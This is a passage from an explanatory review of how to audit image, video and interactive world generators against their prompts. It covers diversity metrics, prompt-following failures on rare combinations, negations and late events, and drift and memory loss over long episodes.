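Human raters are expensive, so researchers often use an automatic measure called the Vendi score. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, compares every pair, and estimates how many distinct kinds of picture the set contains. A set of identical pictures scores 1, and a set of $n$ pictures with nothing in common scores $n$. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the score agreed with their raters about 65 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent when the difference between the sets was large.

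For a prompt audit, the Vendi score has a more basic flaw. It rises when the generator varies its output, but it also rises when the prompts ask for different things. *Conditional-Vendi*, which Jalali and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, removes the variety that comes from the prompts:

$$\text{Conditional-Vendi} = \exp\left[ H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X \odot K_T\right) - H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_T\right) \right]$$

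Here $K_X$ is a table of similarities between the $n$ pictures, and $K_T$ is a similar table for their prompts. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so two results count as alike only if both their pictures and their prompts are alike. $H$ is an entropy calculated from the eigenvalues of a table. The formula subtracts the variety of the prompts from the variety of the picture-and-prompt pairs, then converts the result into an effective number of kinds.

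For two pictures of cats and two of dogs, with similarity set to 1 within a species and 0 between species, the ordinary Vendi score is 2. If all four prompts are "an animal", the prompts have no variety to subtract, so Conditional-Vendi is also 2. If the prompts are "a cat" for the cats and "a dog" for the dogs, they account for all the variety, and Conditional-Vendi falls to 1.

The measure fails when no two prompts are at all similar, because the multiplied table is then the same as the table for prompts, and the score is 1 whatever the pictures contain. Conditional-Vendi therefore needs groups of similar prompts, though it does not need several pictures from each prompt, which Jalali and colleagues count as an advantage. The embedding determines which prompts count as similar.

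Conditional-Vendi was tested on SDXL pictures of ten kinds of animal. One set of prompts left the species out, as in "An animal is drinking from a river", and the other named it, as in "A wolf is drinking from a river". The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of species for both sets. Conditional-Vendi rose clearly when the prompts left the species out, but only slightly when they named it. The experiment shows that the measure works as intended, but not which animals SDXL favours.

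Jalali and colleagues had GPT-4o write 10,000 prompts in various categories and gave them to several image generators. On PixArt-α, prompts about dogs scored 82.81 and prompts about airplanes 21.29. The dog prompts were no vaguer than the others. For example, "A happy dog is walking in the mountains" leaves about as much unspecified as "A massive airplane is ascending at sunset". SDXL and FLUX showed the same pattern. An auditor therefore can't estimate the generator's contribution for one kind of scene and assume the estimate applies to another.

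The fourfold gap may overstate the difference. On a related measure from the same paper, which gives more weight to the most common kinds of picture, the scores were 6.35 and 3.07, a ratio of about two. Jalali and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the embedding. If it distinguishes dog breeds better than aircraft types, that would also widen the gap.

Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia (2024), in *Scendi Score*, pursue the same aim with a different method. They predict each picture's embedding from its prompt's embedding and measure the variety in the part the prediction misses. In one test on simple computer-made scenes of coloured shapes, the Scendi score rose from 2.53 to 3.70 as the number of different shapes went from one to three and the prompts said only "object". When the prompts named the shapes, the score stayed between 2.94 and 2.96. For pictures, their method uses an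 embedding that handles text and images together, whereas Conditional-Vendi can use a separate one for each.

Both measures give one number for whole pictures. An auditor can tell from it that the generator adds a lot to one category of scene, but not whether it adds people, floor tiles or weather, which GRADE can show.

### Do detailed prompts rescue the audit?

A longer prompt that specifies the floor, the lighting and the furniture leaves the generator less to fill in, so its output should vary less from render to render.

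Image generators produce less varied images when the prompt is longer. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, had a language model write 1,000 prompts of 250 to 450 words, close to the length of some of Google's sample prompts for Genie 4. In a controlled test on a sample of these prompts, they generated images with six random seeds from the full prompt, its first three sentences, and its first sentence alone. In every model they tested, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell as the text got longer.

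The images also became more alike in ways the text did not call for. In an example from the model Flux.1-Krea-Dev, adding soft daylight and a shimmering silk gown to a short prompt made the backgrounds and hairstyles more alike, although the prompt specified neither. The Vendi score can't show how common this is, because it covers the whole picture and doesn't separate requested from unrequested detail.

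Ruan and colleagues also offer a short proof that extra detail can't increase uncertainty about the image, but it is weaker evidence than the measurements. The proof relies on mutual information never being negative, which is true on average over all the details one might add, but not for each one. For example, "a box of assorted toys" leaves more open than "a box". The proof also assumes that the generator treats a short prompt as a blend of its possible longer versions, but a generator doesn't have to work that way.

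Longer prompts help an auditor with the attributes they name. A developer who cares about floor colour can tell the language model to specify one in every prompt and then count the colours in the text. That count reflects the output only as far as the generator follows the prompts, and long prompts do not guarantee that it will. Ruan and colleagues asked a judge model yes-or-no questions about whether requested details were present, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". Qwen-Image, the most faithful of their four main models, averaged 95 per cent for content, 87 for style and 78 for spatial layout. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 82, 79 and 68.

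Adding detail to a prompt also introduces new unspecified attributes. An auditor who reads "A mop bucket stands by the door" learns that there is a bucket, but not its colour, whether it is full or how far it stands from the door. GRADE uses about four questions for each everyday concept, so adding twenty objects with one adjective each may leave more attributes unspecified than before. Longer prompts also take more time to audit. A person would need 233 hours to read ten thousand prompts of 350 words each, which is longer than it would take to watch a one-minute episode of each world.

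### Predictable, but not from the text

Renders of a long prompt vary less even in details the prompt does not mention. This makes the next render easier to predict for someone who has seen a few, but not for someone who has read only the prompt. If one generator gives the clinic white tiles in 98 per cent of renders and another gives it grey linoleum just as often, both are highly predictable, but a reader cannot tell from the prompt which material each will produce.

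Five renders are usually enough to find a strong default. A value that appears 98 per cent of the time has a 99.99 per cent chance of showing up in at least three of the five. For a value that only just meets GRADE's threshold of 80 per cent, the chance is 94 per cent.

An auditor could try to guess what the generator will add. Most people would expect a clock to be analogue and a banana to be yellow, and a language model could make similar guesses for thousands of prompts. These guesses rely on knowledge of the world or of the generator, and they work best when the default is a cliché. They are less useful for deciding which attributes have a default, and in GRADE's pooled results between 44 and 61 per cent of attributes had none. A new version of the generator can also make guesses out of date, as it would have for guesses about teachers in Gupta and Brown's comparison.

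A default found in one setting may not hold in another. GRADE found more defaults within single prompts than across the six prompts for a concept, so some must depend on the scene. Five renders are also too few to detect rare exceptions reliably, since a value that appears in 2 per cent of renders will be absent from all five about 90 per cent of the time. A developer can use five renders to find the usual flooring, but not to make sure that there are no knives.

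### From a picture to a world

A world can start from a picture as well as from text. When an image generator draws that picture, the details it adds by default are in the world from the first frame. If it puts a cat on the counter of a clinic, the cat becomes part of the history that shapes later frames, even though no text mentions one.

A developer can therefore check the starting images before paying to generate an episode, and GRADE's method applies to them unchanged. Rassin and colleagues estimate that measuring the shares for one attribute across six prompts costs about $0.75. The check would catch unrequested objects and strong defaults in the opening view, as well as anything requested that is missing from it.

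But a starting image doesn't show what is behind the camera, and an episode gives the generator many more chances to add something. If each new view has a 2 per cent chance of containing an unrequested person and the views are independent, an agent that sees ten of them has an 18 per cent chance of meeting someone. If the people are instead concentrated in a few worlds, the chance could be as low as 2 per cent. Measuring single pictures can't distinguish these cases, because the rate per picture is the same in both.

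The percentages from GRADE shouldn't be applied to generated worlds, because its prompts are only a few words long, far shorter than several of Google's samples, and world generators produce moving scenes that respond to actions. The cause probably does carry over. If the captions for training videos also leave out what seems obvious, a world generator will learn to fill the gaps with whatever those videos usually show.

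Jalali and colleagues provide some evidence on video. They scored clips from three text-to-video models, using prompts from eight content categories. VideoCrafter-1 scored lower than Open-Sora 1.2 on both Conditional-Vendi and a companion measure of how strongly the clips depend on their prompts. Of these two models, then, the less varied one also depended less on its prompts, whereas in GRADE the less varied generators followed their prompts more closely. A developer who notices that a generator's worlds all look alike therefore can't take that as a sign that it follows its prompts.

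## What video generators leave out of the prompt

Generators also leave out things that a prompt asks for, which contradicts the presence claim. Most controlled tests of this use text-to-video models, which turn a prompt into a clip of a few seconds. A clip is not a world, because nobody can steer through it. But researchers can use clips to test whether a model produces the events a prompt asks for as well as the objects, and they can't test for events with still pictures.

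### Three kinds of difficult prompt

Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, gave 1,200 prompts to three models that anyone can download: Mochi, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX. They generated one clip from each prompt on each model, using 400 prompts of each of these kinds:

- A *rare combination* joins things that seldom occur together, such as a snowy beach with waves. When the model fails, it typically shows a tropical beach.
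- A *negation* excludes something, as in a highway at sunset with no vehicles. The vehicles appear anyway.
- A *late event* has to happen well into the clip. One prompt describes a tall sandcastle on a beach where a wave rushes in and washes it flat. Mochi produced a convincing beach and a convincing castle, but the wave never came.

Rare combinations and late events test the presence claim. Negations test part of the absence claim, the part that concerns things a prompt explicitly rules out. A judge model labelled each clip as a success or a failure, with these failure rates:

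| | Mochi | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combinations | 47.2% | 37.5% | 51.8% |
| Negations | 36.5% | 44.2% | 38.8% |
| Late events | 49.5% | 55.5% | 68.8% |

Kang and co-authors had written all the prompts for earlier papers to provoke failures, so these rates overstate how often failures happen in ordinary use. All three models also date from 2024. A developer with ten thousand indoor scenes therefore can't assume that half of them will lose something.

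Each kind has eight categories of 50 prompts, and category failure rates range from 0 to 100 per cent. CogVideoX failed every late-event prompt in which one thing had to cause another. No model failed any negation prompt in which "only" implied the exclusion. An average failure rate therefore depends heavily on which categories a prompt set contains.

### A good clip of an easier prompt

Someone who saw the sandcastle clip without its prompt would assume the prompt was "a sandcastle on a beach" and would not suspect a failure. Kang and Zwicker argue that the model generally drops the difficult part of the prompt and makes a good clip of what remains.

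To test this, they edited each prompt into an easier version. If the prompt had a late event, they cut it. If it had a negation, they deleted the negation and the thing it excluded, leaving "a highway at sunset". If it had a rare combination, they replaced the unusual element with a common one, so the snowy beach became a tropical beach. They then generated a clip from one easier prompt in each category and asked a judge model whether the clip showed the easier scene or the original request.

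The easier scene appeared in all eight clips for late events, six of eight for rare combinations, and four of eight for negations. The negation result is weak evidence, because a highway at sunset may happen to be empty.

This check is weaker than it looks because it covers only 24 clips, and a prompt like "a sandcastle on a beach" was unlikely to produce a wave that flattens the castle anyway. In a more direct test, they asked a judge whether each of 201 clips, chosen so that failures and successes were about equally common, showed the easier scene. The answers matched the original labels for 74.6 per cent of the clips, and many of the mismatches were clips that partly followed the prompt. So it is fair to say that failed clips usually show the easier scene. In some failures, though, the picture itself breaks down. When Kang and Zwicker changed a setting on CogVideoX, 103 rare-combination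 prompts went from success to failure, and 33 of the new clips showed no coherent scene.

An output audit can catch these omissions only by comparing each video with its prompt, because the videos look fine. An inspector who watches for glitches will miss the omissions, and so will software that scores visual quality.

It also means that errors in the frequency claim may tend to overstate how common unusual worlds are. When a prompt for a snowy beach produces a tropical one, an ordinary world replaces an unusual one in the collection. A developer who has a language model write strange scenes to give an agent more variety will get fewer of them than the prompts describe.

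### Whether the text shows which prompts will fail

An auditor could live with omissions if the prompts gave them away. Perhaps long prompts fail more often, or strange ones do. Kang and Zwicker tried three kinds of predictor that use only the text:

- *Complexity* combines five measures, including the prompt's length and the number of things it mentions.
- *Rarity* is a language model's rating, on a seven-point scale, of how unusual the scene is in the real world.
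- *Encoder distance* measures how far apart the full prompt and the easier prompt are once the generator's text encoder, the part that converts words into numbers, has processed them.

They scored the predictors by picking one failing and one succeeding prompt at random and counting how often the failing one gets the higher score. This measure is called AUROC, and a coin toss scores 0.5. With all the text-only predictors combined, the results were:

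| | Mochi | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare combinations | 0.523 | 0.705 | 0.520 |
| Negations | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.771 |
| Late events | 0.637 | 0.583 | 0.648 |

For rare combinations, the text was almost useless on two of the three models. For late events, it was slightly better than guessing.

The figures for negations are high because the test mixes eight negation categories that fail at very different rates, and a prompt's wording reveals its category. Kang and Zwicker discount these figures because the predictors don't separate failing from succeeding prompts within a category. Recognising the category is still some help in a prompt audit, provided that someone has already rendered samples from each category to learn its failure rate.

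The test may also understate how useful the rarity rating is. The language model rated 63 per cent of the rare-combination prompts at 6 or 7 out of 7, so the ratings varied little. A developer's prompts will range from the ordinary to the bizarre, and a rating might separate those better, but nobody has tested this on an everyday prompt set.

#### A score read from the generator

Kang and Zwicker compared these predictors with a score they call *demand*, which they read from the generator while it works. A diffusion model works by predicting, at each step, which noise to remove. At a given step, they obtain three predictions for the same half-finished clip: one with the full prompt, one with the easier prompt, and one with no text. Demand is

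$$D(p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{\lVert \epsilon_{\text{full}} - \epsilon_{\text{easy}} \rVert}{\lVert \epsilon_{\text{full}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}} \rVert}$$

Each $\epsilon$ is a prediction at step $t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of steps over which the score is averaged. The numerator measures how much the difficult part of the prompt, such as the wave in the sandcastle prompt, changes the prediction, and the denominator measures how much the whole prompt changes it. If demand is near 0, the model predicts almost the same thing with or without the wave. If it is near 1, the wave changes the prediction about as much as the whole prompt does. Calculating the score requires only the first quarter of the steps, so it takes about a quarter of the compute needed to generate a clip.

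On all three models, rare combinations that failed had lower demand than those that succeeded. The correlations between demand and failure were −0.18 on Mochi, −0.35 on HunyuanVideo and −0.07 on CogVideoX. Kang and Zwicker added demand to a predictor that already used the text measures and each prompt's category. This raised the AUROC for rare combinations from 0.588 to 0.628 on Mochi, from 0.748 to 0.782 on HunyuanVideo and from 0.689 to 0.739 on CogVideoX.

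These gains are small, and Kang and Zwicker advise against using demand to decide in advance whether a single prompt will fail. Encoder distance compares the same two prompts as demand does, but it is computed before the video model runs. Its AUROC for rare combinations and late events was between 0.44 and 0.55, no better than guessing. Whatever demand measures arises only when the generator processes the text, so reading the prompt more closely is unlikely to reveal it.

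Measuring demand requires access to the model's internal predictions, which a developer who uses a generator over the internet normally doesn't have. The developer might be able to measure it on an open model instead, because demand measured on one model predicted another model's failures about as well as that model's own demand did. However, this result covers only the three models tested.

#### How much depends on luck, and how much on the model

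No one can perfectly predict failures from the prompt alone, because the same prompt may fail with one random seed and succeed with another. Kang and Zwicker ran 160 prompts of each kind on Mochi with three seeds. When a prompt failed, a new seed succeeded 25 per cent of the time for negations, 28 per cent for late events and 32.5 per cent for rare combinations. If every prompt of a kind had the same chance of failing, more than half of those second attempts would have succeeded.

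Some prompts are therefore much more likely to fail than others. By the variance split used earlier, these rates imply that the choice of prompt accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in failure for negations and about half for the other two kinds. The text-only measures capture little of this predictable variation.

Part of the reason is that models don't all fail on the same prompts. The correlation between two models' failures on the same rare combinations was only 0.16 to 0.26. A prompt's length and rarity are the same for every model, so they can't explain why a prompt fails on Mochi and works on HunyuanVideo.

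Changing a single model's settings can have the same effect. The *guidance scale* controls how strongly the generator steers a clip towards the text. Doubling it on Mochi cut the failure rate for rare combinations from 47.2 to 29.7 per cent, but raising it by about 70 per cent on CogVideoX increased the failure rate from 51.8 to 71.8 per cent.

### When a prompt says "no"

An auditor is most likely to consider a prompt safe when it excludes something. A person who reads "a highway at sunset with no vehicles" will record a world without vehicles. A keyword search does no better, since it finds "vehicles" but can't distinguish a request from an exclusion.

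The negation prompts come from *NEGATE* (Kang and Lin, 2026), and many of them exclude something other than an object. For "a person holding a phone but not using it", the video should show the phone but not its use. "A stage that is not unlit" means a lit stage, but Mochi left it dark. An auditor who tracks only objects would not record a failure on either prompt.

Many generators accept a *negative prompt*, a separate instruction that lists what to avoid, but using one didn't help on Mochi. On a set of difficult prompts, the rate of violations was 36.25 per cent with the ordinary prompt and 41.75 per cent when Kang and Lin moved the excluded content into a negative prompt. Their own correction, which adjusts the generator's steps whenever they lead towards the excluded content, lowered the rate to 23 per cent.

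Demand may explain this. Among negations, the prompts that failed had higher demand than those that succeeded, whereas in the other two kinds of prompt the failures had lower demand. "No vehicles" changes the model's prediction a great deal, but Kang and Zwicker suggest that it pushes the clip towards vehicles.

Their evidence for the direction is indirect. If the phrase simply added vehicles, a higher guidance scale should add more, but failures on Mochi did not increase steadily with the scale. On CogVideoX, a higher scale reduced negation failures from 38.8 to 25.5 per cent. They conclude only that, on Mochi, stronger guidance doesn't repair negations.

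Neither paper establishes whether writing "no vehicles" works better or worse than not mentioning vehicles. A third option is to describe what should be there, as prompts with "only" do. The "only" prompts all succeeded, which is encouraging, but their exclusions may have been easy to satisfy.

### How far newer models have improved

Newer models follow prompts better, especially when the prompts describe events. In *LOVE*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) had people rate 58,500 clips from 30 models. They found that most of the models did badly when a prompt specified the order of events, and that how well clips matched their prompts varied more from task to task than visual quality did. Jimeng scored higher for quality than for following the prompt, while Vidu 1.5 did the opposite. A clip's visual quality is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the prompt.

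*VideoVerse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on 300 prompts that contain 815 events. An event counts only if it appears in the right order relative to the others. OpenAI's Sora 2 produced 689 of the events, or 85 per cent. Google's Veo 3 produced 83 per cent, and Wan2.2, which anyone can download, produced 70 per cent. HunyuanVideo produced 55 per cent and a newer version of CogVideoX 52 per cent. Clip length doesn't explain the gap, because Veo 3's eight-second clips scored higher than the ten-second clips of several other models.

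Progress on objects has been much slower. One part of the test measures whether the things in the prompt appear with the right colour, material and shape. Sora 2 scored 177 points, the same as CogVideoX with five-second clips, and the best score was 187. Sora 2 lost a few points because OpenAI's security review blocked four of its clips, but that is too few to change the result much. On this benchmark, a 2025 model is not much more likely than a 2024 one to produce the particular mop bucket a prompt describes.

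Many of the prompts leave an expected result unstated. One says that a fragile egg falls onto a hard floor, and the clip should show it break. Sora 2, the best model, passed 241 of the 315 questions about physics and common knowledge, and the older CogVideoX, with ten-second clips, passed 143. A prompt auditor would naturally assume the expected results, and would be wrong roughly a quarter of the time with Sora 2 and more than half the time with CogVideoX.

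*VideoVerse* used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge. The model's answers matched those of human volunteers on more than 90 per cent of questions. The researchers did not show it the prompts, because a model given the prompt may report things that are not in the clip. They also gave two language models the prompts and questions without any video. GPT-5.1 gave a confident, correct answer 4.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 1.9 per cent.

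Those figures may reflect the language models' caution more than the prompts themselves. An auditor who answered "yes" to every question except those about event order would have been right about Sora 2 about 77 per cent of the time. But nobody could know that figure without watching the clips, and the rule doesn't show which 23 per cent of the answers are wrong.

A prompt can also produce nothing. *Sci-VBench* (2026), which tests 16 more recent models on science prompts, reports that providers' filters rejected six of 150 prompts for Gemini Omni Flash and two for Seedance 2.0. These losses are small but unlikely to be random. If a filter rejects prompts that mention scalpels, most of the missing worlds will be operating theatres. This omission is the easiest for a developer to detect, because it only requires counting the files.

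### When code specifies the scene

If vague language causes the omissions, a more exact specification should prevent them. Hou, Shu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldDraft* by having GPT-6 Astra write programs that build scenes in a physics simulator or a 3D graphics package. Each program sets how many objects there are, how they move, when they collide and where the camera goes. Running it produces a rough video, called a draft. A video model then turns the draft into a realistic clip, guided by a text prompt that gives colours, materials and lighting.

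The test covers 12 video models and 432 cases, made up of 48 scenes with nine versions of each draft. One score, out of 100, measures how well a clip preserves the draft's layout, motion and camera path. It averages several measures, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60 per cent of the objects are preserved. The best model, SolarRenderer, scored 63.3, and the worst, Wan 3.0, scored 44.4. A separate score, for whether the clip has the appearance requested in the text, ranged from 60.9 to 80.4.

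Wan 3.0 was the best at appearance and the worst at preserving the scene. The figures support a milder claim than Hou and colleagues' conclusion that the two goals are in "stark operational tension". Across the 12 models, the correlation between the two scores is −0.49, and without Wan 3.0 it shrinks to −0.20. LynnReal-Omni did fairly well on both, with 60.5 for preservation and 75.5 for appearance.

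More detailed drafts brought the videos closer to the specified structure but slightly further from the appearance described in the prompt. When the drafts went from simple shapes to detailed previews, with all surfaces in neutral colours, the structure score rose for 11 of the 12 models, by 7 to 19 points. The appearance score fell for 11 of the 12, usually by less than 5 points. The researchers attribute the fall to the artificial shading in the detailed drafts, which competes with the text prompt.

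The videos departed from the prompt more clearly when it contradicted the draft. Some drafts showed, for example, blue metal where the prompt asked for red plastic. Colours or materials from the draft persisted in 27 to 64 per cent of such conflicts, depending on the model. The appearance score fell less, by at most 11 points compared with drafts whose colours matched the prompt. A developer who gives a world generator a reference picture along with a prompt may run into the same conflict, and a prompt audit does not check the picture.

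Sometimes the text overrode the draft instead. In a warehouse scene, LynnReal-Omni and Seedance 2.5, the two models with the highest overall scores, replaced the prescribed camera path and shelving with their own. In a scene with twelve sailboats, both models mixed up the colours even though the prompt listed them row by row.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) are more positive about a similar arrangement in *PROWBench*. They tested whether video models reproduce scenes from 170 simulated episodes, and report that general-purpose models such as MiniMax-H3 follow the prescribed paths and events well without special training. In *WorldDraft*, however, MiniMax-H3 had the second-lowest preservation score, 50.7.

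The prompts may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues converted the simulator's record of events into text and gave it to the model along with the rough video. Hou and colleagues kept all motion and camera paths out of the text so that only the draft conveyed them. If so, describing an event in words helps even when code has already determined it. The two benchmarks also differ in their scenes and scoring, so this explanation needs a direct test.

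Code also helps an auditor because the simulator logs every object and event, including those outside the camera's view. A program for the veterinary clinic would record exactly three cages even while the robot faces the other way. An inspector can use the log to decide where and when to check the video, though it doesn't guarantee that the video shows three cages. For each recorded event, Huang and colleagues give a judge model eight frames from around the logged time, with a close-up of the logged location, and ask whether the action happened and had the expected result.

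## How worlds change over long interactive episodes

A clip that matches its prompt for five seconds is weak evidence about a world that an agent explores for a minute or more. Small errors can build up over that time, and the agent keeps reaching places that no earlier frame has shown.

### Why errors build up

A generator that produces one frame after another uses its earlier frames as input. If one frame of the veterinary clinic shows the bars of a cage slightly bent, the next may continue the bend or exaggerate it. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* that, as a result, textures smear and shapes warp in most systems, and the scene stays visually stable for only seconds to a few minutes.

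Training a generator to predict the next frame from clean footage makes this worse, because its input doesn't include the small faults of its own frames until someone uses it. Developers therefore also train generators on long stretches of their own output. Gao and colleagues do this, as do Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds*.

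A separate problem comes from the *context window*, the limited stretch of history that a generator can use. If the delivery robot spends long enough in the corridor, the frames that showed the cages drop out of the window. When the robot comes back, the generator has to produce the front room again from recent frames and the prompt, if it still receives the prompt. The new room may well have three empty cages along one wall, as the prompt specifies, but their size and what hangs above them can change. A longer window needs more memory and computing time, and Gao and colleagues call long-term memory an open problem.

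Errors build up faster in some kinds of world than in others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate text-only environments. Agents completed tasks inside the simulation, and the researchers then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In environments with fixed rules, the replayed actions from one of the trained models succeeded 91 to 96 per cent as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. In WebShop, which is more open-ended, the figure was 67 per cent. These figures don't carry over to video, which can also fail visually, for example when textures smear. But they suggest that a simulated warehouse with strict rules might stay accurate for longer than an open-ended street scene.

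### Three kinds of change

Three different changes can occur during an episode, and studies often call all of them drift or inconsistency:

- *Quality loss* makes the picture worse. The tiles smear and the cages lose their bars, but anyone would still recognise a veterinary clinic.
- *Identity loss* replaces a thing or a place with another of the same kind. The robot returns from the corridor, and the yellow mop bucket is now blue.
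- *Departure from the prompt* makes the world contradict its description. A receptionist walks in although the prompt says "No people", or the clinic gradually becomes a pet shop.

Only a world's departure from its prompt directly tests a prompt audit. If the bucket turns blue, everything the auditor read is still true, because the prompt never gave the bucket a colour. But a receptionist who walks in and stays makes the audit wrong, even if the picture remains sharp and she looks the same every time the robot sees her.

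These kinds of change can overlap. If the prompt asks for three cages and one disappears, the room has lost its identity and also departed from the prompt. Severe quality loss eventually makes requested objects unrecognisable, which effectively removes them.

Identity loss also matters for training. If obstacles tend to vanish when they are out of view, an agent could learn to clear a blocked door by looking away and back.

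### Picture quality over a minute and over an hour

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui et al., 2026) compares 12 world generators using 1,006 tests that last between 10 and 60 seconds. Two of the generators, Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster, are closed products, and anyone can download the other ten. Each test gives the generator a starting picture of an indoor, urban or natural scene, then a fixed sequence of keystrokes for moving and looking around.

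What they call drift is quality loss. Software scores every frame, once for technical quality, such as sharpness, and once for how attractive it looks. The researchers average the scores over three-second windows and compare the best window with the worst:

$$D = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{best}} - \bar{s}_{\text{worst}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{best}}}$$

A drift of 0.20 means that the worst three seconds scored 20 per cent below the best. Comparing only the start with the end would miss worlds that collapse halfway and recover. In the 60-second tests, the technical score of SANA-WM-AR, an open model from NVIDIA, was 0.691 at the start and 0.692 at the end. Yet on average, the worst three seconds of each video scored 16.7 per cent below the best, which was the smallest technical drift of any generator.

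Genie 3 had the smallest drift in attractiveness over 60 seconds, at 20.5 per cent. minWM had the largest, at 58.4 per cent, and its score fell from 0.643 to 0.310, mostly in the first 40 seconds. Some of this drift may come from the scene, since a video will probably score lower when the camera turns from a mountain view to a blank wall, even if the generator renders the wall perfectly. Longer videos also contain more windows, which tends to widen the gap between the best and worst window, so Xu and colleagues compare drift only between videos of similar length.

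Gao and colleagues make a much stronger claim for their own model, LingBot-World-Infinity (also known as LingBot-World 2.0), which they say generates an "unbounded, drift-free interactive world". Their evidence is frames sampled from a single session of about an hour, in which they saw no decay in quality. They call this a qualitative stress test. *LongForcing* (2026) reports similar qualitative tests of up to 24 hours.

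Xu and colleagues tested a downloadable version of LingBot-World 2.0 and found that, in its first-person videos, the worst window averaged 22 per cent below the best for technical quality and 25 per cent below for attractiveness. This doesn't contradict the result of the hour-long session, because a world can vary from moment to moment without getting steadily worse. Gao and colleagues' full system also sharpens frames after generating them, and the two groups may have used different settings. But one session, judged by the people who built the model, can't show how often sessions go wrong.

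The hour also covers 20 scenarios, averaging about three minutes each. Even if the picture quality never declined, an auditor would learn little about most of the session from a prompt describing the opening scenario.

### What the agent finds when it comes back

Xu and colleagues measure identity loss by sending the camera out and back. The return keystrokes reverse the outward ones, so a generator that followed them exactly would show the same places again. None does so reliably, so matching frames by time would compare views from different spots. The researchers instead reconstruct each journey as a cloud of points in 3D space, line up the two clouds, and compare their shapes.

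One part of the score measures how much of the original geometry is still there:

$$S_{\text{ret}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\sigma(C_{\text{out}})}{\delta(C_{\text{out}} \to C_{\text{back}})}\right)$$

Here $C_{\text{out}}$ is the outward cloud and $C_{\text{back}}$ is the return cloud. The denominator $\delta$ is the average distance from a point in the outward cloud to the nearest point in the return cloud. The numerator $\sigma$ is the same distance measured between two random halves of the outward cloud, so it represents the smallest difference the reconstruction can detect. A score of 1 means any change is too small to measure. Swapping the clouds gives a second score, which falls when the return journey contains geometry that wasn't there before. The memory score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

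These are the average first-person memory scores, out of 100, with four of the generators:

| | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 generators | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
| Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| Lyra 2.0 | 73.7 | 69.5 | 53.9 |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 35.2 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 73.0 | 59.8 | 29.9 |

Lyra 2.0, LingBot-World 2.0 and Matrix-Game 3.0 score almost the same in the short tests but very differently in the long ones. Across all 12 generators, a high score in short tests barely predicts how well the score holds up (rank correlation 0.06). An auditor who watches ten seconds of each world therefore can't tell which generator will still show the same room after a minute. Checking how well the generator responds to key presses doesn't help either, because that score fell only from 82.6 to 79.6 between the short and long tests.

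Every generator scored lower for keeping old geometry than for avoiding new geometry. That could mean that the generators lose things more often than they add them, or that the return journeys showed less of the scene. The longer tests probably also cover more ground, so the falling scores would reflect distance as well as time.

The measure also covers only shape. If the clinic's white tiles turn into grey linoleum, the score barely changes because the floor is still flat. For videos that show a character from behind, a judge model separately rates whether the character stays the same. Happy Oyster scored 81 out of 100 on this and Genie 3 scored 78.

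Gao and colleagues report limits in their own model that are consistent with these results. They write that a region outside the context window tends to be "regenerated rather than recalled", and that the world is "persistent in appearance but not in identity". Over very long sessions, characters can change subtly and the art style can drift. "Drift-free" therefore describes picture quality rather than identity.

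Google DeepMind also warns, without giving figures, that visual details and object permanence can drift in Genie 4. It says the drift becomes more noticeable in longer simulations, after several complex prompt edits, or when the user moves around the scene. Every episode of navigation training involves at least one of these conditions. Xu and colleagues tested Genie 3, so their scores can't show how much Genie 4 has improved.

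### Whether the world still matches its text

None of the scores in *WorldRoamBench* measures how far a generated world departs from a text prompt. Its tests start from a picture and follow scripted actions. Genie 3 also received descriptions of the scene and the character, but the researchers didn't check the frames against them. A generator that turned a clinic into a pet shop could score well on both drift and memory if the image stayed as sharp and the walls and counter stayed the same.

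No published study appears to score, minute by minute, how well an interactive world still matches its starting prompt. A judge model can already answer questions about a short clip, so researchers could have it answer the same questions about each minute of an episode. Xu and colleagues report that most other benchmarks for interactive generators use videos of only five to ten seconds.

The closest measurement concerns events rather than the opening description. Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiveWorld* that in current video world models, things out of view stay frozen. If the camera turns away from a dog that is eating and turns back later, the dog is still in the middle of the same bite. The prompt may say that the dog finishes its meal, but a generator that updates only what is in view cannot make that happen while the camera is turned away.

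The LiveWorld system stores the fixed background as a 3D point cloud. For each moving person or animal, it sets up a virtual camera that stays behind and keeps generating video of that subject, guided by text about what the subject should do next. When the main camera returns, the system inserts the updated subject. It runs at most three of these virtual cameras at once.

To test it, they made 100 scenes with four camera paths each. The main camera leaves the starting view and comes back twice within 260 frames, about 16 seconds. A language model writes a script of what should happen at each step, and a judge model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the video follows it. When the camera returned to its original position, the share of correct answers was:

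| | First return | Second return |
|---|---|---|
| LiveWorld | 59.1% | 54.6% |
| Hunyuan-GameCraft-1.0 | 20.1% | 10.3% |
| Spatia | 19.2% | 14.7% |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 7.7% | 5.0% |

Even LiveWorld, which was built for this task, failed about four questions in ten. The comparison favours it, because its designers also designed the test and the other three generators have no mechanism for events out of view. Still, someone who read the scripts and assumed the events took place would usually have been wrong about those three.

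Spatia matched LiveWorld almost exactly at preserving the background but followed the script a third as often. A generator can thus bring back the right room but get the events in it wrong, and an identity test based on the room's geometry would miss that error.

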